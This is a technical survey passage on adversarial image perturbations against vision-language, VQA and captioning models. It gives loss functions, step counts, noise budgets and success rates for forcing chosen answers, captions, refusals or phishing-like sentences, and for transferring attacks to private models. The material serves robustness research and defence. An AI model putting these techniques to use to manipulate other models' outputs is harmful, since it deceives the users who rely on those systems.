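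On any scale, the baselines used far more noise than the generator and did less damage, which suggests poor tuning. Zeng and colleagues had needed an RMSE of only 0.4 grey levels with iterative FGSM on another VQA model. The Carlini-Wagner baseline, as Sharma and colleagues write it, unusually uses plain cross-entropy instead of the difference of logits. It minimises the same kind of objective as the generator, but directly over the pixels of one image. With the same $\lambda$, a well-run optimiser should do at least as well on that image as a generator that has to work across the whole dataset. The experiment shows that a generator can find effective noise in one pass, but it is weak evidence that this works better than a careful attack on each image.

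In the published examples, attacks that distorted the attention map typically changed the answer too. Asked what was in the top right corner, the model still correctly answered "tree" under FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner version, but answered "pole" under the generator's attack. As with the maps in the 2018 study, the noise may have altered the map and the answer separately. In *Induced Attention Invariance*, Sharma, Kalra and Morency nevertheless based a defence on the hypothesis that protecting the attention map protects the model.

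### Putting attention into the loss

The attack in *VIP* does act on attention directly. Its purpose is privacy: it hides one region of a picture from a VLM and leaves the rest readable. Most current VLMs use a transformer as their vision encoder, which cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. In every layer, each patch collects information from all the patches as a weighted sum of their "value" vectors. If $R$ is the set of patches to hide, the attack minimises

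$$\sum_{\text{layers, heads}} \Big( \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in R} a_{ij} + \lambda_v \sum_{j \in R} \lVert v_j \rVert \Big)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, and $v_j$ is the value vector of patch $j$. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own weights. Lowering the weights reduces how much information other patches receive from the hidden region, and shortening the value vectors reduces it further. The sum covers only the early layers, to stop the information before it spreads to other patches.

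On three VLMs, the attack reduced detection of the hidden objects by up to 98%, while descriptions of the rest of the image stayed similar. The main experiments did not limit the size of the noise, so this figure can't be compared with results obtained under a fixed noise limit. The loss doesn't use a question or an answer, and the attacker needs access only to the encoder.

### Matching the features of another image

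Chaturvedi and Garain turned the usual aim of an attack around in *Mimic and Fool*. Most attacks keep the picture looking the same and change the answer. Theirs makes a picture that looks completely different and keeps the answer. If $f$ is the feature extractor, the network that turns an image into $d$ numbers, the attack minimises

$$\frac{\big\lVert f(\mathrm{trunc}(I)) - f(I^{ori}) \big\rVert_2^2}{d}$$

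where $\mathrm{trunc}$ cuts pixel values to the range 0 to 255. For N2NMN, the attack starts from a black image and runs Adam for 2,000 updates, with an initial learning rate of 0.0125. The finished image looks like noise to a person, but its features resemble those of the original photograph.

One such image works for every question because N2NMN uses the pixels only through the feature extractor $f$, so its answer to a question $Q$ about an image $I$ has the form $g(f(I), Q)$. If two images have the same features, the model must give both the same answer to any question, including questions the attacker never considered. In practice the features match only approximately, and the small remaining difference can still change some answers.

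The test used 1,000 photographs with 5,208 questions. For 1,707 of the questions, N2NMN gave the same answer for a black image as for the photograph. The attack succeeded on 3,049 of the other 3,501, or 87.1%.

A second version, One Image Many Outputs, starts from a photograph of food and makes only 500 updates at half the learning rate, so the result looks natural and still looks like food to a person. N2NMN answered 72.8% of the questions as if it had received the other photograph, again excluding questions where the model gave the same answer for both original photographs. The reported noise corresponds to an RMSE of about 11 grey levels.

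Chaturvedi and Garain also ran the 2018 attack starting from the same food photograph. It succeeded every time, with an RMSE of about 5. The perfect score fits the evidence on plausible targets, since each target was an answer that N2NMN already gives to the same question about another photograph. The lower noise also makes sense, because the 2018 attack only has to change what matters for one answer, while a feature match has to reproduce everything the extractor computes, whether or not any question depends on it.

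How much time the feature attack saves depends on the number of questions per image. One Image Many Outputs took 36.5 seconds per image and the 2018 attack took 8.77 seconds per question, so the feature attack is faster from the fifth question onwards. The test data had about five questions per image, so the two attacks took nearly the same time overall. The full 2,000-update version takes about 146 seconds per image and would be faster only with at least 17 questions.

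Feature extractors discard much of the detail in an image, so very different images can have nearly the same features. The attack can also succeed when the extractor discards nothing, because the features only have to be close enough to lead to the same output. Chaturvedi and Garain tested this on i-RevNet, a classifier whose features are a one-to-one encoding of the image, so no two images share exactly the same features. The attack succeeded on 86 of 100 images when it could change each pixel value by at most 2 grey levels, and on all of them with a limit of 10.

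N2NMN uses a public ResNet-152 without further training, so an attacker could compute these images without access to N2NMN itself. However, the images are specific to their extractor, and captioning models with different extractors described the starting photograph instead.

### Attacking only the vision encoder of a VLM

Many VLMs are also built around public encoders, which makes the same approach attractive. The targeted attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* minimises the mean squared difference between the features of the altered image and those of a target image. This is the loss used in *Mimic and Fool*, with a limit on the noise. The untargeted version maximises the distance from the original image's features. It has to start with a little random noise, because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the original image.

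The experiments paired 1,000 source images with random target images, so an attack might have to make the model mistake a dog for a bedside lamp. Each attack made 50 updates. The table shows success rates in percent and noise budgets as a share of the pixel range.

| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.20 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
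| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 97.5 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 97.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The description nearly always changes when the features are moved away from those of the original image in any direction. It is much harder to move them close enough to those of a particular image, and this almost never worked on Phi-3.5-Vision.

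These budgets are large, allowing each pixel value to change by 13 to 51 grey levels, while other encoder attacks succeed with 2 or 4. The noise is hardly visible in the published tank-to-ambulance example, but that example uses the smallest budget. A change of 51 grey levels could well be visible.

The success rates also depend on a second language model, Granite-4.0-micro, which compared two one-sentence descriptions and returned "true" or "false". An untargeted attack counted as a success if the descriptions differed in their main idea, object or action. Two accurate descriptions of a busy photograph can differ in this way, so some successes may be judging errors. A control with random noise would show how many, but the paper has none. In the targeted tests, the 2% success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision may come largely from judging errors and randomly paired images that happened to show similar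 things. None of the tests used a specific question.

It is also unclear which update rule the method uses, because the text names iterative FGSM but the pseudocode uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. With raw gradients, many pixels might never change by close to the full budget, so a larger budget would make little difference. The targeted results for three of the four models are nearly flat across budgets, which fits this explanation, but those attacks may instead have reached a ceiling. It would be worth trying both rules when reimplementing the method.

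### Which features to attack, and how to measure the distance

*VEAttack* shows the effect on question answering more clearly. Its tests used an untargeted attack on CLIP, a public encoder trained to match images with captions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA v2, which was 74.5 without an attack.

| Features attacked | Measure | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
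| Class token | Cosine similarity | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Class and patch tokens | Cosine similarity | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| Patch tokens | Cosine similarity | 42.9 | 38.4 |
| Patch tokens | Euclidean distance | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| Patch tokens | K-L divergence | 59.4 | 33.2 |

The class token is a single vector that summarises the whole image. LLaVA passes only the patch tokens to the language model, so noise aimed at the class token affects the answer indirectly.

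Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. An untargeted attack can increase the Euclidean distance just by lengthening a vector. Moving from (3, 4) to (6, 8), for example, covers a distance of 5 without changing direction. *VEAttack* gives the related explanation that a Euclidean loss may concentrate on a few dimensions that the next layer hardly uses. At 4/255, however, the Kullback-Leibler (K-L) divergence, which measures the difference between probability distributions, lowered accuracy by five points more than cosine similarity did.

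This ranking may not hold for targeted attacks. The mean squared error is zero only when the features match exactly, but feature vectors with a cosine similarity of 1 can still differ in length. The mean squared error is therefore a more natural choice for imitating an image's features than for moving away from them.

*PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to guide a feature attack, giving more weight in the loss to patches that receive more attention from the class token. It also pulls the features towards a "prototype", the average features of a group of unrelated images. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 4/255, the plain feature loss reduced the VQA v2 score by 48.4%. Attention weights alone raised the reduction to 50.9%, the prototype alone to 52.2%, and both to 54.2%.

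On TextVQA, where the questions are about text in the image, attention weights alone made the attack slightly weaker, lowering the reduction from 72.8% to 72.3%. With 500 samples per dataset, differences this small could be due to chance. Recomputing the weights partway through a longer attack, which also used the prototype, had a clearer effect, raising the reduction on TextVQA from 81.1% to 86.3%. Attention is a useful guide here but accounts for only a small part of the attack's strength.

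### Why questions are harder to disrupt than captions

The same noise does less harm to question answering than to captioning. At 4/255, the attack in *VEAttack* lowered caption scores on the COCO dataset by 94.5% on average across three VLMs, but lowered accuracy on VQA v2 by only 45.2%. The two scores measure different things, and the language prior helps a model guess answers but not captions. Accuracy on TextVQA, where guessing helps less, fell by 75.7%.

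Measurements of attention inside the language model fit this explanation. The average attention from output tokens to the user's instruction was 0.47 in question answering and 0.35 in captioning. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) likewise found that context in the question reduces the effect of altered images. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, performance fell by only 8.10%.

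### What the attacker gains and gives up

Encoder attacks take less computation because they don't require backpropagating through the language model. In the four VLMs that *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* covers, the encoder has between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. An attack on the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

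An attack with access to the full model can still be stronger than one on the encoder alone. On TextVQA, the encoder attack in *VEAttack* reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy to 10.1% in 6.7 hours, while an ensemble of attacks through the whole model reduced it to 0% in 37.8 hours.

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that these attacks don't depend on the question. The researchers altered images for the VLM Otter, with a budget of 8/255, and people judged its responses to ten prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts included general questions, such as whether there was a pen in the image, and detailed ones that asked for a full description.

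| Method | Captions | General questions | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight random noise | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Attack through the whole model | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Attack on encoder features | 88.4% | 69.8% | 78.4% |

On captions, the attack through the whole model was nearly as effective as the feature attack, but on general questions it did little better than random noise. Noise computed from a model's output apparently works best on the prompt used to compute it, whereas damaged features affect every prompt. The first row is a control and shows that the model made some errors even without an attack.

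An attacker who alters image features gives up direct control over the answer. In an untargeted feature attack, the attacker doesn't choose which wrong answer the model gives. In a targeted one, the attacker chooses a target image, but not the words the model will produce. To get a "yes" to "Is there a stop sign in front of the car?", the attacker could match the features of a photograph that shows one. To change only the color the model reports for a traffic light, the attacker would need a target image of the same scene with the light in a different color, and would have to match its features closely enough to preserve that detail.

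An attacker with access to the whole model can combine an exact reply with independence from the question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, added an attention penalty to the usual loss on a target reply:

$$\sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{y} \max\Big(0,\; r - \frac{\bar a_{img}(y)}{\bar a_{txt}(y) + \tau}\Big)^2$$

For each token $y$ of the reply, $\bar a_{img}$ is the average attention $y$ gives to an image token, and $\bar a_{txt}$ is the average it gives to a question token. The small constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero. With $r = 1.5$, the penalty disappears once an image token receives about 1.5 times as much attention as a question token. This shift of attention toward the image makes the reply depend less on the question's wording.

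The test used a budget of 16/255 and counted only replies that matched the target character for character. On questions unrelated to the image, the attack succeeded 66.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 95.7% on InternVL-2.5, compared with 1.6% and 3.5% for plain PGD. In a separate test with one target reply on InternVL-2.5, removing only the attention penalty reduced success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%. This direct comparison, which *Attend and Attack* lacks, shows that changing attention greatly helps the attack. However, the altered image produces the same sentence whatever the user asks, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", while an image with matched features can produce a fitting answer to each question.

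## From a fixed list of answers to generated text

A model that generates text builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of choosing from a list of 3,000 answers. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and adds one to the text, until it produces an end marker. Each step is a classification that depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written. An attacker can still use gradients, but the loss has to cover the whole sequence of classifications.

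### Cross-entropy over a sequence

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its cross-entropy is a sum:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x,\, Q)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $Q$ the question, $y_l$ the token at position $l$ and $y_{<l}$ the tokens before it. A targeted attack lowers this sum for a chosen answer, and an untargeted attack raises it for the correct one. If the answer is a single token, the sum reduces to the target term of the 2018 attack.

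Suppose the target is "a stop sign" and each word is one token. The table compares two altered images and omits the end marker. The rival is the most probable token other than the target token at the same position.

| Token | Image A, target | Image A, rival | Image B, target | Image B, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| stop | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| sign | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
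| Loss of the whole answer | 1.82 | | 2.02 | |

Image A has the lower loss, but the attack fails on it. If the model always picks the most probable token, it writes "a" and then a more probable rival to "stop", perhaps "red". The 0.90 probability for "sign" then no longer applies, because the loss computed it with "stop" as the preceding token. With image B, the model writes the full target. Because the loss is a sum, a very probable token can offset one that is less probable than its rival, but a single such token is enough to make the model depart from the target.

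An exact sentence is harder to force than a label, mainly because one pattern of noise has to make the model produce every token. If it succeeded for each token of a ten-token sentence on 95% of images, independently of the others, the model would produce the whole sentence for only about 60% of images.

Scoring is harder too. Exact match is clear but rejects paraphrases. Some researchers accept any output that contains the target, and others compute its similarity to the target. Untargeted attacks are usually measured by the fall in accuracy, as in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, which holds the question fixed. Similarity scores such as BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's word vectors, can be hard to interpret. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, the average BERTScore under one attack on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.895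 at the smallest budget to 0.845 at the largest. The text evidently changed, but BERTScore doesn't measure how many answers became wrong.

### Keeping the boxes and replacing the captions

The 2018 paper already contains an attack on generated text. Xu and colleagues attacked DenseCap, a dense captioning model that proposes 1,000 regions of an image, ranks them by confidence and writes a caption for each with a recurrent network. Its training loss has five terms, four for placing the boxes and one for the captions. The attack reuses this loss with false labels, pairing each correct region with the same target caption. Minimising the loss over the pixels changes the captions but keeps the boxes in place. A distance term with a constant weight limits the noise. Unlike the VQA attack, this one has no rival term or distance threshold.

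The Caption A test combined five target captions with 1,000 images, and Caption B combined 1,000 target captions with five images. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of the model's five top-ranked captions had a METEOR score above 0.15 against the target. METEOR measures word overlap and gives credit for related word forms. The attack succeeded in 99.65% of Caption A cases and 97.24% of Caption B cases. All 17 failures in Caption A had the target "white clouds in blue sky". The appendix, however, mentions 148 failures in Caption B, which would make the rate 97.04%.

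Exact matches were much rarer. For three of the five Caption A targets, the top-ranked caption was identical to the target on more than half of the images. For the other two, the paper reports only that the rate was at least 30%, averaged over the top-ranked captions. Some of the inexact captions would still be useful to an attacker. For example, when the target was "a key on a keyboard", one altered image produced "a keyboard on a keyboard". Xu and colleagues also note that DenseCap involves randomness and may caption the same image differently on another run.

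The high rates depend on a lenient test, which counts one loose match in five as a success. There is also no matching rate for unaltered images, and a street photograph might match "a window on a building" without any noise. The 100 hand-picked Gold cases are better evidence because their target captions had nothing to do with the pictures, and the attack failed on only one of them.

In one altered image, DenseCap still drew its boxes around plates but captioned them all "a window on a building". A model can therefore locate an object correctly and still be made to describe it wrongly. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the boxes would withstand an attack, because this attack was designed to preserve them.

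### Forcing an exact caption

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, set a stricter goal: the model had to write the target caption word for word. Their method, Show-and-Fool, attacks Show-and-Tell, which passes an image through a convolutional network and writes one caption with an LSTM. It applies the Carlini-Wagner loss once per word:

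$$\sum_{t} \max\Big(-\kappa,\; \max_{k \ne S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big)$$

Here $S_t$ is the target word at position $t$, $z_t^{(k)}$ is the logit of word $k$ at that position, and the margin $\kappa$ is 1. Once a target word's logit exceeds every other word's by more than the margin, its term stays at −1 and has no gradient. On image A in the table, "a" leads by 1.10 and "sign" by 2.89, so only the term for "stop", which trails by 0.29, still affects the pixels. Cross-entropy would still give "a" a gradient, with a weight of 0.40.

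The total for image A is −1.71 and for image B −1.59, so even this loss gives a slightly better score to the image on which the attack fails. Its advantage is that it gives a better direction for the next step.

The full objective is the caption loss multiplied by a constant, plus the squared Euclidean distance. Chen and colleagues searched for the constant in five rounds, running Adam for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.005 and using the tanh substitution to keep pixels in range. They used captions the model had generated for other photographs as targets, so that it could produce every target sentence.

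The attack made the model produce the exact target caption for 95.8% of 1,000 images. It captioned a stop sign, for example, as "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." The noise had an average Euclidean norm of 2.213, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. At the usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels, this is an RMSE of about half a grey level, so faint that rounding pixel values to whole grey levels could undo some attacks. Using ordinary cross-entropy as the loss gave similar results.

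A second version asks only that certain keywords appear somewhere in the caption:

$$\sum_{j} \min_{t} \max\Big(-\kappa,\; \max_{k \ne K_j} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K_j)}\Big)$$

For each keyword $K_j$, the minimum selects the position where that word is closest to being the model's top prediction. The attacker no longer knows the full sentence, so the method feeds the model's current caption back in as context and refreshes it every five steps. Two keywords may also have a small loss at the same position, as when "dog" and "cat" are the top two predictions for the second word, but only one can appear there. The method therefore blocks any position that another keyword already occupies.

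The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time with one keyword, 97.5% with two and 96.0% with three. With "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" as keywords, the model captioned a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee." Attacks with two or three keywords needed slightly more noise on average than attacks targeting a complete caption, even though they left the rest of the wording open.

Attacking the image classifier instead of using a loss on the caption's words worked badly. Chen and colleagues altered 800 images until Inception-v3, the type of network that Show-and-Tell uses for its features, gave each one a chosen label. Only 22.4% of the captions included any word for that label or a broader category after the Carlini-Wagner attack, and only 34.5% did after iterative FGSM.

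### Why some words are harder to force

An attack's success also depends on the design of the captioning model. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested three models. Its better method for complete captions maximises the log-probability of the target, which is equivalent to minimising the summed cross-entropy. It produced the exact target caption in 99.3% of cases on Show-Attend-and-Tell and 99.2% on SCST, but only 44.0% on Show-and-Tell.

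Show-and-Tell receives the image features once, before the first word, while the other two models receive them at every word. In Show-and-Tell, the noise can therefore affect later words only through the network's running state, and the success rate for individual words did fall towards the end of the caption. Show-Attend-and-Tell uses attention to draw on the image again for each word, which seems to have made exact control easier. The models also used different image encoders, so the design of the caption generator may not explain the whole gap.

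The 44.0% also looks low beside the 95.8% that Chen and colleagues reported on the same kind of model. When Xu, Wu and colleagues ran Show-and-Fool, it reached 65.9%, while their own method reached 71.3% with more noise. They used a constant weight between noise and loss, whereas Chen and colleagues searched for a weight for each image. This probably explains much of the difference, although the targets and some other settings also differed.

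Specifying less of the caption can make the attack harder. Xu, Wu and colleagues fixed most words at their exact positions and left one, two or three free. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, success fell from 99.3% for complete captions to 91.5%, 75.9% and 56.0%. A free word can change what the model is likely to write next, which makes the fixed words after it harder to produce. Show-and-Fool's keyword version avoids this because its keywords can appear anywhere in the caption.

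They also tried sentence forms that were rare in the training captions. In their examples, only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced a passive sentence, and none of the three models produced an attributive clause. These few examples don't establish a general pattern, but the failures resemble those caused by the language prior in VQA models.

### OpenFlamingo and the cost of an exact sentence

Attacks on VLMs applied the same loss to free-text question answering. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo, a 9-billion-parameter model that joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model. Their untargeted attack uses 500 steps of Auto-PGD to raise the summed cross-entropy of a correct answer. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 questions from each dataset. OK-VQA contains questions that need outside knowledge, and VizWiz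 contains questions and photographs from blind people.

| Dataset | No attack | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |

Changing each pixel value by at most one grey level removed nearly all correct answers. The model's accuracy was already low, which limited how far it could fall in absolute terms, but it lost about 94% of its correct answers on OK-VQA. The attack made only one of the accepted answers to each question less likely, so the model could have switched to another correct one, but it rarely did. Including four example images with answers in the prompt gave almost no protection.

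Schlarmann and Hein tested targeted attacks only on captions. The next table, for 100 images and a budget of 1/255, shows how much more work it takes to produce an exact sentence. CIDEr measures how similar a caption is to human captions. In the main test, the model scored about 84 on unaltered images.

| Auto-PGD steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
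| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

Ten steps already halved the quality of the captions without forcing a single target.

The success rate also depended on the target sentence. With 500 steps and a budget of 1/255, "Please reset your password" appeared in 51.66% of outputs and "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" in 4.00%. At 4/255, the rates rose to 100% and 83.80%. These figures count any output that contains the target sentence, even if the model wrote other text around it.

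### One image for many questions

Noise computed for one question often fails on the next. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, tried to make a single image produce the same reply whatever the user asks. The obvious approach is to minimise the loss over several questions at once. Their Cross-Prompt Attack, CroPA, also makes those questions harder during the attack:

$$\min_{\delta_v} \max_{\delta_t}\; L(x_v + \delta_v,\; x_t + \delta_t,\; T)$$

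$T$ is the target reply, $\delta_v$ is the noise added to the image $x_v$, and $\delta_t$ is a change to the vectors $x_t$ that represent the question's tokens inside the model. The attack adjusts $\delta_v$ to lower the loss and $\delta_t$ to raise it, using sign-gradient steps for both and usually making several image updates for each question update. The attacker then discards $\delta_t$ and uses only the noisy image.

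When Luo and colleagues looked up the nearest real token to each altered vector, they always got the original token back, so the changes don't reword the question. The altered vectors lie between those of real tokens, where no actual question could lie. Training the image noise against them therefore covers more variation than extra questions can supply.

The table shows how often OpenFlamingo replied with exactly "unknown" at a budget of 16/255. General questions, such as "Are there balloons in the image?", can be asked about any photograph. Specific questions come from VQA v2 and are about the particular picture shown.

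| Attack | General questions | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Computed with 1 question | 24% | 39% |
| Computed with 10 questions | 67% | 86% |
| Computed with 100 questions | 70% | 85% |
| CroPA with 10 questions | 92% | 98% |

Increasing the number of questions from 10 to 100 barely raised the success rate, whereas CroPA's altered vectors raised it substantially with the same 10 questions. On another VLM, BLIP-2, CroPA raised success from 68% to 86% on general questions and from 81% to 90% on specific ones. CroPA was considerably weaker with a smaller noise budget. At 8/255, OpenFlamingo gave the target reply to 53% of general questions and 75% of specific ones.

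CroPA made OpenFlamingo answer "metaphor" to 96% of general questions and 99% of specific ones, although "metaphor", unlike "unknown", is not a conceivable answer to most questions. The 2018 attack couldn't make MCB answer "partly" to a question about an animal. The noise budget doesn't explain the difference, since CroPA's l-infinity limit of 16 is stricter than the 2018 attack's RMSE limit of 20. OpenFlamingo can write any word in its vocabulary after any question, and its language prior did very little to prevent an absurd answer here.

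Length didn't determine success either. Attacks targeting "I need a new phone" succeeded on 83% and 85% of the two kinds of question, while those targeting the shorter "I cannot answer" succeeded on only 58% and 67%.

Luo and colleagues' untargeted results are oddly weak. With 10 questions, CroPA changed the model's answer on 62% of general questions and 77% of specific ones. But the targeted attack produced the reply "unknown" far more often, and that reply also counts as a changed answer unless the model gave it originally. The lower rates therefore reflect an ineffective untargeted loss and aren't evidence of robustness.

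Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, reproduced CroPA's main findings and extended the experiments to LLaVA. They measured CroPA's running time at more than six hours for 50 images on a 48 GB graphics card, or over seven minutes per image. Their improved version generates a picture that matches the target text and first moves the altered image's features towards that picture's, instead of starting from random noise.

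### Current models and driving questions

Small noise does much less damage when the loss has little to do with the answer. With a budget of 1/255, the attack in *Mind the Spike* (2026) usually succeeded in switching unusually large internal activations on or off in recent open VLMs, but accuracy on VQA v2 fell only from 72.6% to 70.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 63.8% to 58.9% on InternVL3.5-4B. OpenFlamingo lost nearly all its correct answers at the same budget when the loss acted directly on the answer. The newer models may also be more robust, so these figures can't separate the two explanations. The older LLaVA-1.5 lost about half its accuracy to Auto-PGD at 2/255.

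A contest at the CVPR 2026 conference tested a harder kind of question answering. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, describe scenes from a moving car, each with six camera images and about eight questions on traffic, risks and the car's next action. A model can compare the views, so noise in one image may leave the answer visible in another. Entrants altered the images and could add text to the questions. Each answer earned

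$$(100 - J) \cdot \bar S \cdot 0.99^{n}$$

where $J$ is a language model's rating of the answer's correctness, $\bar S$ the average similarity of the altered images to the originals, and $n$ the number of characters added to the question. The score is therefore not a success rate, and an attacker also gains points when the model errs without help.

The team WZBC_AbeLiuXL, which finished third, left the questions unchanged and maximised the cross-entropy of the clean answers over all six images together. It chose no wrong answers as targets because the questions were too varied, ranging from yes-or-no checks to open descriptions. The team capped each answer's loss:

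$$\widehat{CE} = c \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{CE}{c}\right)$$

Without a cap on each answer's loss, an answer that is already very improbable can keep dominating the sum. With $c = 5$, an answer with a loss of 1 keeps 96% of its gradient and one with a loss of 10 keeps only 7%, so more of each step goes toward suppressing answers the model still gives. The margin in Show-and-Fool similarly limits the influence of words that already score highest.

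This loss gave a weight of 4 to questions about signs and barriers and to questions about safe actions, and weights between 1 and 3 to the other types. A second loss pushed the image features away from their original values. The attack used momentum FGSM with 1,500 steps. Its noise budget varied between 8/255 and 10/255, with more noise allowed on objects and regions that drew the model's attention.

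| Version of the attack | Official score |
|---|---|
| Feature loss on all six views | 50.23 |
| Budget adapted to regions and attention | 52.62 |
| Feature loss on single random views added | 53.92 |
| Loss on selected clean answers added | 62.26 |
| Difficult and safety questions weighted more | 64.58 |
| Loss capped with $c = 8$ | 68.16 |
| Loss capped with $c = 5$ | 71.19 |

The answer loss appears to bring the largest gain, 8.34 points, but part of that may come from a change of test. The score of 53.92 is also the team's result in the first phase of the contest, and its result in the second phase, which had new scenes and a second model, is 71.19. The table may switch from the first phase to the second at the answer-loss row, and most of the leading teams scored much higher in the second phase. The 6.61 points from capping the loss are easier to trust, though the team says some other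 settings varied slightly between submissions.

The second-place team, team_tong, tested whether the noise had to cover the whole picture. Confining it to boxes around the relevant objects lowered the team's own estimate of its score from 65.72 to 50.15 or less, so the surroundings evidently affect these answers too. The team's final attack allowed changes of up to 32/255 and added short phrases to most questions.

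Each second-phase score averages two results, one on a model that the teams could study and one on Dolphins, a driving model whose identity the organisers kept hidden until the contest ended. None of these scores therefore measures a white-box attack alone.

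## Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

Many widely used VLMs have private weights, so an attacker has to compute the image on an accessible model, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the private one.

Xu and colleagues tested transfer on the 100 Gold cases. Of the images made for MCB, 79 also fooled N2NMN, and 60 of the images made for N2NMN fooled MCB. These rates were higher than earlier work on image classifiers had suggested. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* had found that targeted images computed on one classifier almost never produced the chosen label on another. To improve transfer, it proposed computing each image on several classifiers at once, and some of these images fooled Clarifai, a commercial image recognition service.

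Xu and colleagues attribute their high transfer rates to the image features, which both models take from the same pre-trained ResNet-152. Noise that changes these features changes them in the same way for both models, which differ only in their later layers. An attacker with MCB therefore had a copy of N2NMN's image encoder, so N2NMN was only partly hidden. The study did not test this explanation on a victim model with a different encoder. *Mimic and Fool* gives it some indirect support, because its images worked only with the feature extractor they were made for.

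The gap between 79 and 60 is probably too large to be chance. One possible reason is that the attack usually gave the target a higher probability on MCB than on N2NMN, so images made for MCB could lose more of their effect when transferred to N2NMN. The Gold set was also a favourable test, because every target suited its question and so the language prior did not work against the attack.

### Surrogates without an answer layer

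By the early 2020s, developers typically pre-trained the leading VQA models on a large public collection of images with captions, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers. An attacker can often download the pre-trained model but not the fine-tuned one. The pre-trained model usually has no layer that scores answers, so it doesn't produce the answer logits, such as the one for "red", that the 2018 loss requires.

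Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, met the same difficulty with tasks such as finding the caption that matches a picture, which have no fixed classes. Their method, Co-Attack, pushes the model's internal features, or embeddings, away from their original values. It replaces one word of the text first and then computes the image noise with the new word in place:

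$$\max_{x'}\; D\big(E(x', q'),\, E(x, q')\big) + \alpha\, D\big(E(x', q'),\, E(x, q)\big)$$

Here $x$ and $q$ are the original image and text, $x'$ and $q'$ are the altered ones, $E$ is the joint embedding, and $D$ is the K-L divergence. The first term measures the effect the noise adds to that of the changed word, and the second measures the combined effect of both changes. The weight $\alpha$ is 3.

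The order matters because separate changes to image and text can work against each other. Zhang and colleagues tested this on visual entailment, where a model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture. On a model called ALBEF, image noise alone succeeded 77.3% of the time. Adding an independently computed word change lowered the rate to 70.6%, while Co-Attack, which coordinates the two changes, succeeded 79.3% of the time.

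Visual entailment has three classes, so these three attacks could use the class scores. When Zhang and colleagues computed the independent changes from embeddings instead, the rate was 52.7% on ALBEF, about 18 points lower, and it fell by a similar amount on a second model, TCL. Embeddings can replace the missing answer scores, but the attack is considerably weaker. All of these attacks were white-box, with a budget of 2/255, and none involved question answering.

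### From a pre-trained model to its fine-tuned version

*VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) applied feature attacks to VQA models that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker has the public pre-trained model, and the victim is a version fine-tuned on private data. The image part of the attack lowers the cosine similarity between the features of the original and altered images in every block of the image encoder and of the transformer that combines image and text. Because the attack uses every block, the attacker doesn't have to guess which features the fine-tuned model still relies on.

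The attacker then gives the image to the victim model. If the answer hasn't changed, the method goes back to the original image and tries replacing words in the question. If that also fails, it alters both together, recomputing the noise for each candidate wording in turn. The attacker needs the victim's answers during the attack but never sees its weights.

The table gives success rates in percent on VQA v2.

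| Model | Image noise only | Word changes only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 65.2 | 17.2 | 78.1 |
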